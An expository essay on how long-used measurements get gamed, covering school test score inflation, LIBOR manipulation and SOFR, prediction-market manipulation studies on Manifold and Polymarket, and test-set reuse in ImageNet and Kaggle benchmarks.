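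The researchers also checked whether unfamiliar question formats could explain the lower scores. They wrote a test with the same content as the district's but different types of question, including open-ended ones. They expected it to be harder for everyone, so they also gave it to pupils in two other districts and used those results to adjust the scale. One of these districts had low-stakes testing, and the other had high stakes attached to a different test. Pupils in the audited district still scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading on the new test than on their own. Pupils in the other districts had faced the same unfamiliar questions, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the difference.

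Richard Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, objects that the case for score inflation rests on little evidence, much of it from this one study of an unnamed district and unnamed tests. Without those names, outsiders cannot repeat the study. The comparisons with NAEP address part of the objection because they use public data from many states, but they cannot rule out other explanations as precisely as the 1991 checks did.

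In England, the exam regulator Ofqual has tried to measure how long people take to get used to a new exam. When an exam changes, exam boards lower the mark needed for each grade to protect the first pupils who take it. If performance then improves, the boards raise the mark again. Ofqual followed these grade boundaries in more than 1,500 exam units after the reforms of 2010 and 2011. It estimated that, if the boundaries had stayed the same, results would have improved by about 2% a year for three years and 0.5% a year after that. Examiners who compared scripts from different years saw broadly the same pattern. These exams contain new questions every year, so getting used to the style and structure of a test seems to be enough to raise scores.

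Rising grade boundaries do not show how much of the improvement came from better learning. England has a separate check for English and maths at age 16, the National Reference Test, which has no consequences for the pupils who take it. After another reform of the exams, maths results on this test had risen at the higher grades by 2019, which the regulator had expected as teachers got used to the new exam. English results fell at one grade, which it had not expected, according to Ofqual's *NRT annual statement 2019* (2019). Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) puts the share of pupils at grade 7 or above in maths at 23.9%, up from 19.9% in 2017. The maths gains were therefore not confined to the official exams, though practising for those exams may also help pupils with similar questions on the reference test.

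Few people outside the schools could have noticed score inflation without an audit. Parents saw rising results, and districts had little reason to invite questions about them. One district withdrew from the 1991 study weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of exposure. School tests had years of use and high stakes, but often lacked informed opponents and effective repairs. Under those conditions the tests got worse with age, because teachers learned what recurred and teaching it kept raising scores. A new test could be more accurate at first because nobody had yet learned what it left out, if pupils understood the format well enough to show what they knew.

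## LIBOR and SOFR: a long-used interest rate that few could challenge

Score inflation lasted partly because parents and pupils could not see it. The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and for years a few bank employees were able to move it by sending an email. The losers included banks, investment funds and large companies, which were much better equipped to notice than parents and pupils were. Lenders used LIBOR to set the interest on business loans and mortgages, and traders used it to settle derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on some other price or rate. LIBOR dates from 1969, and by 2012 the contracts tied to it had a face value of well over $300 trillion.

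### How banks set the rate

The British Bankers' Association, a trade body for banks in London, ran LIBOR and chose the banks that took part, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). Sixteen banks set the dollar rate. Shortly after 11 every morning, each bank stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks for periods ranging from overnight to 12 months. For each period, an agent dropped the four highest and four lowest quotes and averaged the other eight.

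Suppose the quotes run from 4.01% to 4.16% in steps of 0.01. The middle eight are 4.05% to 4.12%, and their average is 4.085%. Then suppose the bank at 4.05% quotes 4.20% instead. The agent drops this quote because it is the highest, but the 4.13% quote, previously too high to count, takes the bank's place in the middle eight. The average rises to 4.095%.

The bank has moved the rate by one basis point, or one hundredth of a percentage point. For a trader due to receive three-month LIBOR on $10 billion, that is worth $10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼ = $250,000. Dropping the extreme quotes limits the damage, since a quote of 40% would have had the same effect as one of 4.20%. But if the bank at 4.06% also raises its quote, the rate rises by two basis points.

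### How traders and banks moved it

In November 2005 a supervisor of derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York emailed the colleague in London who submitted the bank's dollar quotes. His traders were about to receive one-month LIBOR on some $15 billion and wanted it higher. The colleague submitted 4.295% instead of 4.29%. The other seven quotes in the middle eight were all 4.29%, so LIBOR rose by only 0.00063 percentage points. This was worth about $7,800 over the month, very little on $15 billion, but it cost the bank nothing and the traders could ask again.

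*Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) reprints similar messages that American investigators found at Barclays. One trader wanted a low one-month rate and a high three-month rate on the same day. Some traders arranged false quotes with people at other banks. Others went through brokers. Submitters often asked brokers where rates stood, and a broker who earned large commissions from a trader sometimes gave them whatever answer suited that trader. The British prosecutions over LIBOR and its euro equivalent, EURIBOR, covered conduct from 2005 to 2010.

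Banks also had a reason to understate their borrowing costs, whatever positions their traders held. The Association published each quote with the name of the bank that submitted it, and during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 a high quote looked like a sign that the bank was in trouble. Later research found that LIBOR had stayed substantially below banks' actual borrowing rates. Journalists had noticed the understatement in 2008, partly because the quotes were implausibly close together. The traders' requests were harder to detect because they pushed the rate up on some days and down on others, depending on positions that outsiders could not see.

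Regulators in several countries fined banks more than $9 billion in total. Deutsche Bank paid the most, about $3.5 billion, followed by UBS with $1.5 billion.

The criminal prosecutions were less successful. Britain's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people, nine of whom were convicted. The best known was Tom Hayes, a yen derivatives trader at UBS and then Citigroup, who was sentenced to 14 years in prison, later reduced to 11. Hayes admitted asking submitters for quotes that helped his trading, but said he had asked only for figures within the range they could honestly give. The trial judge told the jury that a quote influenced by commercial interest could not, as a matter of law, be genuine. In July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this direction was wrong and quashed the convictions of Hayes and Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader whose case concerned EURIBOR. The court held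 that a quote was false only if the submitter did not believe it, which was for the jury to decide. It added that a properly directed jury would have had ample evidence to convict either man.

In October 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned six more convictions, including one that followed a guilty plea, according to updates to the Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025). One of the original nine convictions remains.

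### Why decades of use did not harden it

The Supreme Court's reasoning also explains why outsiders could hardly prove a quote wrong. Under the definition, a bank quoted the rate it *could* pay, which was an opinion about a range of possible rates. On many days the bank had no recent loan to compare its quote with. Duffie and Stein cite data covering a little under half of the market in which banks borrowed without collateral from banks and other lenders. In those data, a typical day from 2011 to early 2014 had 25 to 30 three-month loans worth about $1 billion in total, and the quietest days had only a handful.

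Contracts worth around $100 trillion depended on that three-month rate, 100,000 times the amount borrowed in a day. As Duffie and Stein acknowledge, this compares one day's borrowing with contracts built up over years, but even one day's trading in LIBOR derivatives was about 1,000 times the borrowing. Each new contract increased the amount of money that depended on the rate, but a bank could still move the rate just by changing its quote.

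Many people had opposing interests in LIBOR, since every derivative tied to it had one party that gained when the rate rose and another that lost. But the losing party could not submit a rate unless it was a panel bank, and it could not see why a submitter had chosen 4.295% over 4.29%, or even tell that it had lost anything. Panel banks with opposite positions might have accidentally cancelled out some of each other's distortions, but that is a weak safeguard when traders at different banks can cooperate.

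The British Bankers' Association, which oversaw LIBOR, had little reason to look for abuse because it represented the banks it was supposed to supervise, and a scandal would have embarrassed them. Parliament did not make it a specific crime to submit misleading figures to a benchmark until 2012, so prosecutors had to charge earlier conduct under the broad common-law offence of conspiracy to defraud.

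Users could not easily leave LIBOR either. A trader who wants to buy or sell quickly prefers the contract that everyone else trades, and from the 1980s that contract used LIBOR. Duffie and Stein argue that most users of interest-rate derivatives had no need for a rate that included the risk of a bank failing. They used LIBOR anyway because its market was so large, and none of them gained by switching alone. LIBOR's long survival was therefore poor evidence of its accuracy.

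When regulators began to punish false quotes, banks had a new reason to stop quoting. The EURIBOR panel shrank from 44 banks to 26 by June 2014. Duffie and Stein warned that legal risk could drive so many banks off the LIBOR panel that nobody could calculate a reliable rate.

### Weighting trades by size

An obvious repair is to base the rate on actual loans instead of opinions, so that a manipulator has to borrow or lend at a bad price. This helps only if there are enough loans. Suppose LIBOR had been an average of $1 billion of real three-month loans, weighted by size. A trader who arranged $100 million of that borrowing at ten basis points above the market rate would raise the average by one basis point. The overpayment would cost $25,000, but the trader with $10 billion in contracts would still gain $250,000.

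The same thing happens in other thin markets. Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*, cites the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets, where a trader spent $10 million pushing up a token's price, used the token as collateral to borrow and withdraw more than $116 million, and then defaulted.

Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust benchmark design*, study how to calculate a benchmark when the people whose trades go into it also profit from the result. The administrator wants the benchmark to be close to the true market rate, but individual trades differ from that rate for innocent reasons, which causes estimation error, and some traders distort their prices on purpose. The administrator cannot tell which trades are distorted, but can choose how much weight to give trades of each size.

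If distortion were impossible and every loan were an equally noisy guide to the market, equal weights would be best. With 100 equally weighted loans, random errors would mostly cancel, and the average's typical error would be a tenth of a single loan's. If one loan had half the total weight, the typical error would be about half of a single loan's.

But equal weights make it cheap to manipulate the benchmark with small loans. Overpaying by one basis point on a three-month loan of $1 million costs $25. If that loan is one of 100 with equal weight, it raises the benchmark by a hundredth of a basis point, which earns the trader with $10 billion in contracts $2,500. Weighting loans by size in a $1 billion market cuts the gain to $250. A $100 million loan then has 100 times the influence but also costs 100 times as much to distort, so small loans no longer move the benchmark more per dollar spent.

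The best weights balance the two problems. According to the 2014 introduction to the paper, quoted by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2014) in *頑健なベンチマークの設計*, small trades should count for almost nothing because distorting them costs little. Weight should never fall as trades get larger, but all large trades should count almost equally. Otherwise a trader with a very strong motive could dominate the result with one huge distorted trade. LIBOR was close to the worst case by this standard, because a quote with no loan behind it is like a trade of size zero, yet each of the middle eight quotes had an eighth of the weight.

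Traders can exploit weights that level off for large trades by splitting a large trade into smaller ones. If a loan of $500 million counts for about as much as one of $50 million, splitting the large loan into ten $50 million loans gives it nearly ten times the weight. Duffie and Dworczak show that when the administrator cannot detect or deter such splitting, the best unbiased weighted average is the ordinary volume-weighted one, in which a loan counts in proportion to its size.

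They also found that the best benchmark usually allows some manipulation. An administrator can sometimes choose weights that remove every incentive to cheat, but those weights may ignore so much honest information that the benchmark becomes less accurate overall.

### SOFR and what it would cost to move

American regulators eventually moved dollar contracts to the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), and LIBOR was out of use by 2024. SOFR measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US Treasury securities, according to the New York Fed's *Secured Overnight Financing Rate Data*. Most of these loans are repurchase agreements, or repos, in which the borrower sells a security and promises to buy it back the next day. The New York Fed, a branch of the central bank, calculates the rate from these trades, excluding some loans made at unusually low rates, which lenders accept because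 they want a particular security.

The volume of transactions underlying SOFR averaged $806 billion a day in 2018 and $1.03 trillion in 2020, according to *SOFR trading surged at year end*. On 13 March 2026, the New York Fed recorded a volume of more than $3 trillion and a SOFR of 3.65%.

One way to compare SOFR with LIBOR is by the cost of moving each by a given amount. Zhang (2019) builds such measures for derivatives, using a model in which a trader buys the underlying asset to raise the benchmark and each further purchase is less worthwhile. Rough figures are possible even without a full model.

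SOFR is a volume-weighted median, the rate on the middle dollar when every dollar lent is ranked from the lowest rate to the highest. On 13 March, a quarter of the volume lay between 3.65% and 3.71%. If the loans were spread evenly over that range, raising the median by one basis point would take about $250 billion of extra borrowing at 3.66% or more. The table shows what it would cost to keep a three-month payment one basis point higher, an increase worth $250,000 to the trader with $10 billion in contracts.

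| Benchmark | What the trader does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | Gets one bank to change its quote | Nothing |
| Average of $1 billion in real loans | Overpays by ten basis points on $100 million | $25,000 |
| SOFR | Overpays by one basis point on $250 billion every night | $6.25 million |

The SOFR figure is an estimate. Real loans cluster at certain rates, and borrowing on that scale would push up the rates that other borrowers pay, so a smaller sum might be enough. A trader could also recover part of the cost by overpaying a friendly lender. But the trader would need $250 billion in Treasury securities to borrow against, and the New York Fed would see the trades. More importantly, the gain grows with the trader's position, so this manipulation would pay for itself if the trader held SOFR contracts on more than $250 billion.

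Using a median also means choosing which attacks to guard against. Hernando-Veciana ranks benchmarks by the lowest cost of moving them to a given level. The mean is best if the cost depends on how far each price moves, and the median is best if it depends only on how many prices the manipulator changes. SOFR fits this pattern. If SOFR were a volume-weighted mean, the same one-point rise would cost at least $75 million, but a trader could achieve it with $3 billion of loans at ten percentage points above the market, which would hardly affect the median.

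When both kinds of cost matter, the best choice can be a trimmed mean, which drops the extremes and averages the rest. LIBOR used this formula, which was reasonable but could not make up for banks being able to change their quotes at no cost.

### Objections to SOFR

SOFR is harder to manipulate partly because it measures the rate on loans backed by Treasury securities, which carry almost no risk, rather than what a bank pays to borrow without collateral. During the 2007–2009 crisis, LIBOR rose by several percentage points while Treasury rates fell. A bank that had tied its loans to a nearly riskless rate would have earned less interest on them just as its own borrowing became more expensive. This is why Duffie and Stein wanted to keep an improved LIBOR for bank lending and move most derivatives to a safer rate. Leaving out bank risk makes the measure more valid for someone who wants protection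 against changes in the general level of interest rates, but less valid for a bank that wants to protect its lending margin.

SOFR can also jump when cash is scarce. It rose from 3.66% on 24 December 2025 to 3.87% on 31 December and was back at 3.64% by 8 January, according to YCharts' *Secured Overnight Financing Rate*. Derby (2026) reported in *Year end sees record borrowing from Fed’s standing repo operation* that financial firms borrowed a record $74.6 billion from the New York Fed's standing repo operation on 31 December. The benchmark overnight repo rate reached 5.25% on 17 September 2019, according to *SOFR futures volumes surge as overnight repo rates spike*. Such jumps can reflect what borrowers really paid, so they are not evidence of gaming. Averaging also reduces their effect, since one day at 0.21 of a percentage point above normal adds only about 0.002 of a point to a three-month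 average. But averaging creates a practical problem for borrowers because they can calculate their payment only near the end of the period, whereas they knew their three-month LIBOR payment in advance.

SOFR's short history gives limited reassurance. Its first value date was 2 April 2018, according to ALFRED's *SOFR Averages and Index Data*, and traders distorted LIBOR for several years before outsiders found out. The repo market is also much older than SOFR, so only the benchmark is new. The better reason to trust SOFR is the amount of real lending a manipulator would have to outweigh. That protection would weaken if the lending shrank while the contracts tied to SOFR kept growing.

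## Prediction markets: many traders, and new rules for settling bets

The companies and funds that lost money to LIBOR manipulation could not submit their own rates. In a prediction market, where people bet on future events, anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade against it and will profit if they are right. If informed opponents can protect a metric, they should be able to do it here.

The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If it costs 50 cents, a person who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and the purchase raises the price. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain by betting the other way. People read the price as a probability, so 55 cents means a 55% chance. A candidate who wants to look like a winner therefore has a reason to push the price up, even at a loss.

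### Why a manipulator should attract opponents

On Manifold, a platform where users create most of the markets, an algorithm takes the other side of each bet. It holds a stock of "yes" shares and a stock of "no" shares, and in the simplest case the price of a yes share is the number of no shares divided by the total number of shares. With 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. If a manipulator spends 105.5 units of the site's currency on yes shares, the algorithm adds 105.5 shares to each stock. It then gives the manipulator 201 yes shares, which keeps the product of the two stocks at one million and raises the price to 55%.

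If the true chance is still 50%, the manipulator's shares are worth 100.5 on average, an expected loss of five. Another trader can buy "no" shares until the price returns to 50%, paying 95.5 for shares worth 100.5 on average. This trader's expected gain of five equals the manipulator's expected loss.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a prediction market in which a manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders do not know. The average target has no effect on prices, because the other traders expect a push of that size and allow for it. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because well-informed traders can profit from the unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading, which gives more people a reason to become informed.

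Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* describes manipulators as noise traders, people whose trades are unrelated to the asset's value. A large purchase still raises the price if nobody responds to it. The argument applies only when other traders have had time to respond and some of them have both independent information and enough money to trade on it.

Laboratory results are mixed. Hanson, Oprea and Porter found in 2006 that traders anticipated a manipulator's biased orders and discounted them, which left prices as accurate as before. In later laboratory markets, single-minded manipulators with plenty of money stopped prices from reflecting what the other traders knew.

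### The historical record

In the early twentieth century, American politicians sometimes bet on themselves to make their victory look more likely. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that the economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied these attempts and found that they moved prices only briefly. Rhode and Strumpf also tried to move prices themselves, placing 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 presidential election. At a racetrack, Colin Camerer made random bets on horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

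Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, point out that historical cases do not show where the price would have gone without the manipulation. If a candidate's price rises after a suspicious bet and then falls, the fall may be a correction or a response to bad news. Fifteen experimental bets in two linked markets are also too few to detect a small effect that lasts for weeks.

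### Random bets in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi got around both problems by randomising their bets across 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. In each market they bought YES shares until the price rose by five percentage points, bought NO shares until it fell by five points, or did nothing. They recorded about 600,000 hourly prices, from the day before the bet until 30 days after it, and checked once more at 60 days. Because the bets were assigned at random, other news should have affected the groups equally on average.

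The markets covered subjects such as artificial intelligence, American politics and the war in Ukraine. Each had at least ten traders, and the average was 27. Users could not turn Manifold's currency, mana, back into cash, but they could donate their winnings to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. They also competed on public rankings.

The bets at first created a gap of ten points between the markets pushed up and those pushed down.

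| Time after the bets | Gap in average price | Share of the original gap that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

In their preregistered plan, Rasooly and Rozzi guessed that the gap would be about three points after a week. Even after two months it was nearly twice that, so a single five-point bet was still moving the price by almost three points on average. The 60-day estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly three to eight points. Excluding the 46 markets that had already closed raises the estimate slightly, to 5.9 points.

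Traders had very little incentive to correct these prices. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by five points. In the worked example above, the trader who restored the price expected to gain five mana, worth five cents to a charity.

Another reason is that traders learn from prices. If a price rises from 50% to 55%, some people will assume the buyer knew something. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders whose beliefs were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. When these traders ignored the price in forming their beliefs, they undid about 40% of a five-point shock, and a market of 61 such traders undid 82%. When every trader took the market price as the best available estimate, they undid none of the shock.

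Manifold's prices were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 40% happened about 40% of the time. But calibration is measured across the whole platform, so errors in single markets can go undetected if some prices are too high and others too low. Random bets in both directions would produce such errors.

### Which markets corrected the price

The gap shrank faster in busier markets. For most features, Rasooly and Rozzi split the sample at the median and compared the gaps after one week. They also compared questions that appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, with questions that did not. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature had no effect.

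| Feature | Gap where high or present | Gap where low or absent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the last 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.04 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.06 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.07 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.10 |
| Total trading so far | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.19 |

All five differences have the sign the model predicts, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The Metaculus result is interesting because an outside forecast gives traders a reason to think a price is wrong, but only 9% of the markets had one, so that comparison is imprecise. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the gap had disappeared after a week.

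These results do not test the effect of market age. Rasooly and Rozzi recorded when each market opened and excluded those less than a week old, but did not report separate results for older and younger markets. Older markets have had more time to collect traders, comments and trading volume, so the effects of age could be confused with the effects of any of these. Total trading, which builds up over a market's life, had the weakest statistical support. This hints that the current number of traders matters more than past trading volume, though the experiment was not designed to compare the two.

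Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at close to one for one. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of these markets, a number chosen to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect after a week. They moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. After six days, the initial eight-point gap had shrunk by 42%, to 4.6 points. Prices corrected faster than in the main experiment, but at a similar rate to those in the charity-currency markets that had traded within the previous day, so trading activity may explain the difference better than real money does.

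These results may understate the danger, because a determined manipulator could bet repeatedly in one market. They may also overstate it for larger shocks, since other traders would find a sudden 30-point jump less believable than a five-point one. Nobody has run the same experiment on the largest election markets, where both moving a price and correcting it cost far more.

### Changing the result

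Traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price because the manipulator has made a bad bet, but this may not hold if the manipulator can influence the result. An employee who bets that a product will ship late may be able to delay it, and colleagues who bet on punctual delivery will then lose money even if their forecast was sensible. They therefore have good reason to stop trading rather than push the price back.

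Every contract has a settlement rule, the measurement that determines who is paid. Few traders can change the result of an election. But when a contract depends on the price of an asset, any trader with enough money can raise that price by buying the asset just before settlement.

Polymarket, a large prediction-market platform, launched a five-minute Bitcoin contract on 12 February 2026. It pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start, and a new window opens every five minutes. Until August, the settlement rule used a single price at the final instant. That price came from Chainlink, a service that combines data from many exchanges. Traders who profit from price differences between exchanges keep those prices close together, so a purchase on Binance, the largest exchange, can also move the combined price.

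Dai and colleagues studied 16,073 of these contracts, covering the first eight weeks. In the median contract, people traded about 105,000 shares, each worth $1 if it won. Over the same five minutes, Binance handled $3.15 million of Bitcoin trades, 30 times as much. But Bitcoin's price typically changed by less than 0.07% in five minutes, so a manipulator could decide a close contract by moving the price slightly in the last few seconds, without having to outweigh all that trading.

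After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%, relative to the rest of the window and to the months before any such contract existed. In the 6% of contracts that were still close to even ten seconds before the end, where this trading could affect the result, the increase was about 3.9 times as large as in the others.

Within ten seconds of settlement, the price reversed about a tenth of its last movement on average, and about a quarter in the close contracts. This did not happen before the launch. Real news should have had a lasting effect on the price, so the reversal suggests that some of the trading had another purpose. Opposing traders on Binance corrected the price, much as Hanson and Oprea would expect, but only after the bets had been settled. On Polymarket, professional traders reduced their standing offers to buy and sell in close contracts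 by about 64% in the final seconds, compared with other contracts.

### Who gained $8.2 million

To find the contracts most likely to have been manipulated, Dai and colleagues compared net trading on Binance in the last ten seconds of each contract's window with the amount in a typical ten-second interval earlier in that window. They flagged the top tenth, 1,613 contracts, where the final amount was at least 16 times the typical one. This cutoff is a convention that would flag a tenth of the contracts in any sample, so the number flagged does not measure how common manipulation was.

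A side with at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end lost 1% of the time in normal contracts, but 34% of the time in flagged contracts where the burst went against it. This shows that late trading could overturn a nearly certain result, but not why people traded, since a large late purchase would change some results whatever the buyer's motive.

Dai and colleagues argue that hedging, one innocent motive, does not fit the data. A firm that has sold many "up" contracts may buy Bitcoin to limit its losses if the price rises. In their view, a nearly decided contract leaves little to hedge, and a firm would normally build its hedge gradually, as it sold contracts, but the trading came in one burst at the end.

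They then looked for accounts that had traded in at least five flagged contracts and made at least $2,000 from them. Of roughly 243,000 accounts, 821 met this test. Together they gained $8.2 million on the flagged contracts and about $0.1 million on all other contracts. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million on the flagged contracts, and professional market makers lost $0.6 million.

The $8.2 million is therefore the total gain of a group selected partly for its profits, before subtracting Polymarket's fees and any losses on Bitcoin trades. Some of these people may have been lucky or well informed. Dai and colleagues inferred manipulation from profits and did not observe anyone's intentions or match Polymarket accounts to Binance trades.

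A rough calculation shows why pushing the price could be profitable. In flagged contracts, net trading in a typical earlier interval was about $18,000, so a burst 16 times as large would be about $290,000. A buyer who overpaid by 0.05% on that amount would lose $145, plus trading fees. The 821 accounts together gained an average of about $5,100 per flagged contract.

### Longer contracts and averaged prices

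The pattern was almost absent from Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract, which used the same settlement rule. Trading in the final burst rose by only 7%, with no detectable effect on the size of price movements and no reversal. Dai and colleagues explain this with a model in which a longer contract gives prices more time to move away from the starting level, so a last-second push is less likely to decide the result.

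The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. If Bitcoin's price follows a random walk, its typical change over 15 minutes is √3, or about 1.7, times its change over five. A push of a given size would then decide the result about 58% as often, which alone seems too small a difference to cut the burst from 50% to 7%. The fifteen-minute figures also come from that contract's first four months, before the five-minute one existed, when perhaps nobody had yet thought of the trick. Later, the reversal was larger when both contracts settled at the same moment, so the longer contract may have increased the reward for a push.

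The other remedy was to change how the settlement price is calculated. On 7 August 2026, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on the average price over 30 seconds, and a week later it extended the period to 60 seconds. If a trader holds the price 0.06% higher for the last ten seconds, the settlement price rises by 0.01% under the 60-second average, compared with 0.06% under the old rule.

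Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the 60-second rule with the first 79 days under it. Before the rule, when a burst of trading went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 27% of the time, compared with 0.7% in normal contracts. Under the rule, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%. The extra trading in close contracts also disappeared, and there was little sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the full minute.

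Profits fell just as sharply. The 921 accounts that met the profit test in the earlier period made $7.4 million on flagged contracts in that period and $8,000 in the later one. Some decline was likely anyway, because accounts chosen for unusually good results tend to do worse later, and only 323 of the 921 were still trading. The change in how often a late burst decided the result is better evidence that the new rule worked.

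Despite several months of heavy trading, the pattern in close contracts was nearly as strong in the summer as in the spring. It disappeared only when Polymarket changed the rule. Polymarket fixed the problem within six months of launch, much faster than LIBOR was fixed, partly because every Polymarket trade is on a public blockchain where outsiders can follow each account's profits. Dai and colleagues posted their first version on 30 June, Bloomberg reported it on 15 July, and Polymarket announced the change on 30 July. The later data end in October, so it is unclear whether someone will find a way to exploit the average.

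### Old measurements under new rules

People had traded Bitcoin for more than a decade before this contract existed, and its price came from some of the busiest exchanges in the world. But heavy trading over a day does not make the price at a single second hard to move, and the contract created a new reward for moving it. When a bet relies on an old measurement, the measurement's age matters less than how hard it is to change the exact reading used to settle the bet.

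Prediction markets can also settle bets on measurements other than prices, such as temperature. In April 2026, suspicion arose that someone had interfered with a thermometer at a Paris airport, an old instrument that had come to be used for settling bets, in order to win money. An investigation followed. An odd reading and a well-timed bet would justify an investigation, but proving tampering would require evidence that somebody altered the instrument or its data, and naming a culprit would require evidence linking that person to the act. Separately, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reported that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July. That order does not establish whether anyone tampered with the thermometer.

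A thermometer can serve forecasters well for decades and still be a poor way to settle a bet. Forecasters can compare a strange reading with other stations and ignore it, but a contract may have to pay out on it. Suppose a bet depends on the day's highest temperature at one station. Warming the sensor by four degrees for ten minutes could decide the result, but it would raise a 24-hour average by less than 0.03 degrees. Using the middle reading from three nearby stations would also limit the effect of tampering with one of them. Settling the bet on either measure would change what people are betting on, from one station's high to the day's average or the wider area's temperature.

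## ImageNet and language-model tests: what years of reuse did to the scores

AI researchers also judge who is ahead by one measurement, usually the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed test. For example, they train an image classifier on labelled photographs, then measure its accuracy on a test set, which contains labelled photographs not used in training. A model that has only memorised its training photographs will do badly on the test set.

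A model's test score is a fair estimate of its accuracy the first time somebody uses the test set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, because reusing it invalidates the statistical guarantees. In practice, researchers try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best test score. Suppose 1,000 versions all have a true accuracy of 75%, and their errors are unrelated. The luckiest version will score about 76.4% on a test set of 10,000 photographs and about 88% on a test set of 100.

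This is the regressional effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, and it can happen without anyone trying to cheat. It can also build up over several steps. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), an analyst used held-out data to check which variables were related to the answer, built a classifier from those variables, and scored it on the same data, which made the classifier look better than it was. Researchers call this overfitting to the test set, and they expected to find a lot of it after years of competition on one benchmark.

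### New photographs for an old benchmark

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs from the website Flickr, sorted into categories. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced a new test set of 10,000 photographs after researchers had competed on ImageNet for almost ten years. The team took candidates from Flickr with upload dates similar to those of the original photographs and gave online workers the original labelling instructions. They also made 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

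Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. When each model was allowed five guesses per image, the best model's drop on ImageNet equaled about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as these four of the 65 or so ImageNet models show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
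| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Later models lost slightly less on the new test sets than earlier ones did. If reuse had caused the fall in scores, the later models should have lost the most, because their designers had years of earlier test scores to learn from. Each extra point on the original test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, so the progress of those years carried over to new images.

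Recht and colleagues take these slopes as a sign that better models are also more robust, but part of the effect is arithmetic. A model that is nearly always right tends to lose fewer points when the images get harder. One way to allow for this is to convert each accuracy into standard deviations on a normal curve. The best CIFAR-10 model (98.4% on the old images, 95.5% on the new) and one of the weakest (85.6% and 73.1%) then both fall by about 0.45 standard deviations, so by this measure they are about equally robust.

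Something other than reuse must explain most of the fall. Chance differences between two samples of photographs would account for only about one point. Recht and colleagues suspect that the new photographs were slightly harder. To see how much this could matter, they built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how many workers had to agree that a photograph showed its category. Compared with the original test set, accuracy was two points higher on the set with the most agreement and 12 points lower on the set with the least.

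The choice of photographs can therefore cause a fall of this size. It is less clear that it caused the 12-point fall, because the set that produced that fall matched the original most closely on worker agreement. The study also does not rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by a similar amount. Detecting that would require a second test set drawn at random from the original photographs and kept hidden, and Recht and colleagues knew of none.

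Researchers have suggested two reasons why reuse might have done so little harm. Model developers may act only on clear improvements, which makes small lucky differences matter less. The models may also be so similar that trying 1,000 of them gives far fewer than 1,000 separate chances to be lucky. On CIFAR-10, many of the models did make the same mistakes.

### Kaggle's hidden second score

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, avoids the problem of mismatched photographs. It normally splits each test set at random into a public and a private part, which makes the two about equally hard. Contestants submit answers to the whole test without knowing which questions are in which part. They see their public score throughout the competition, but the private score decides the winner. Anyone who has overfitted to the public part should do worse on the private part.

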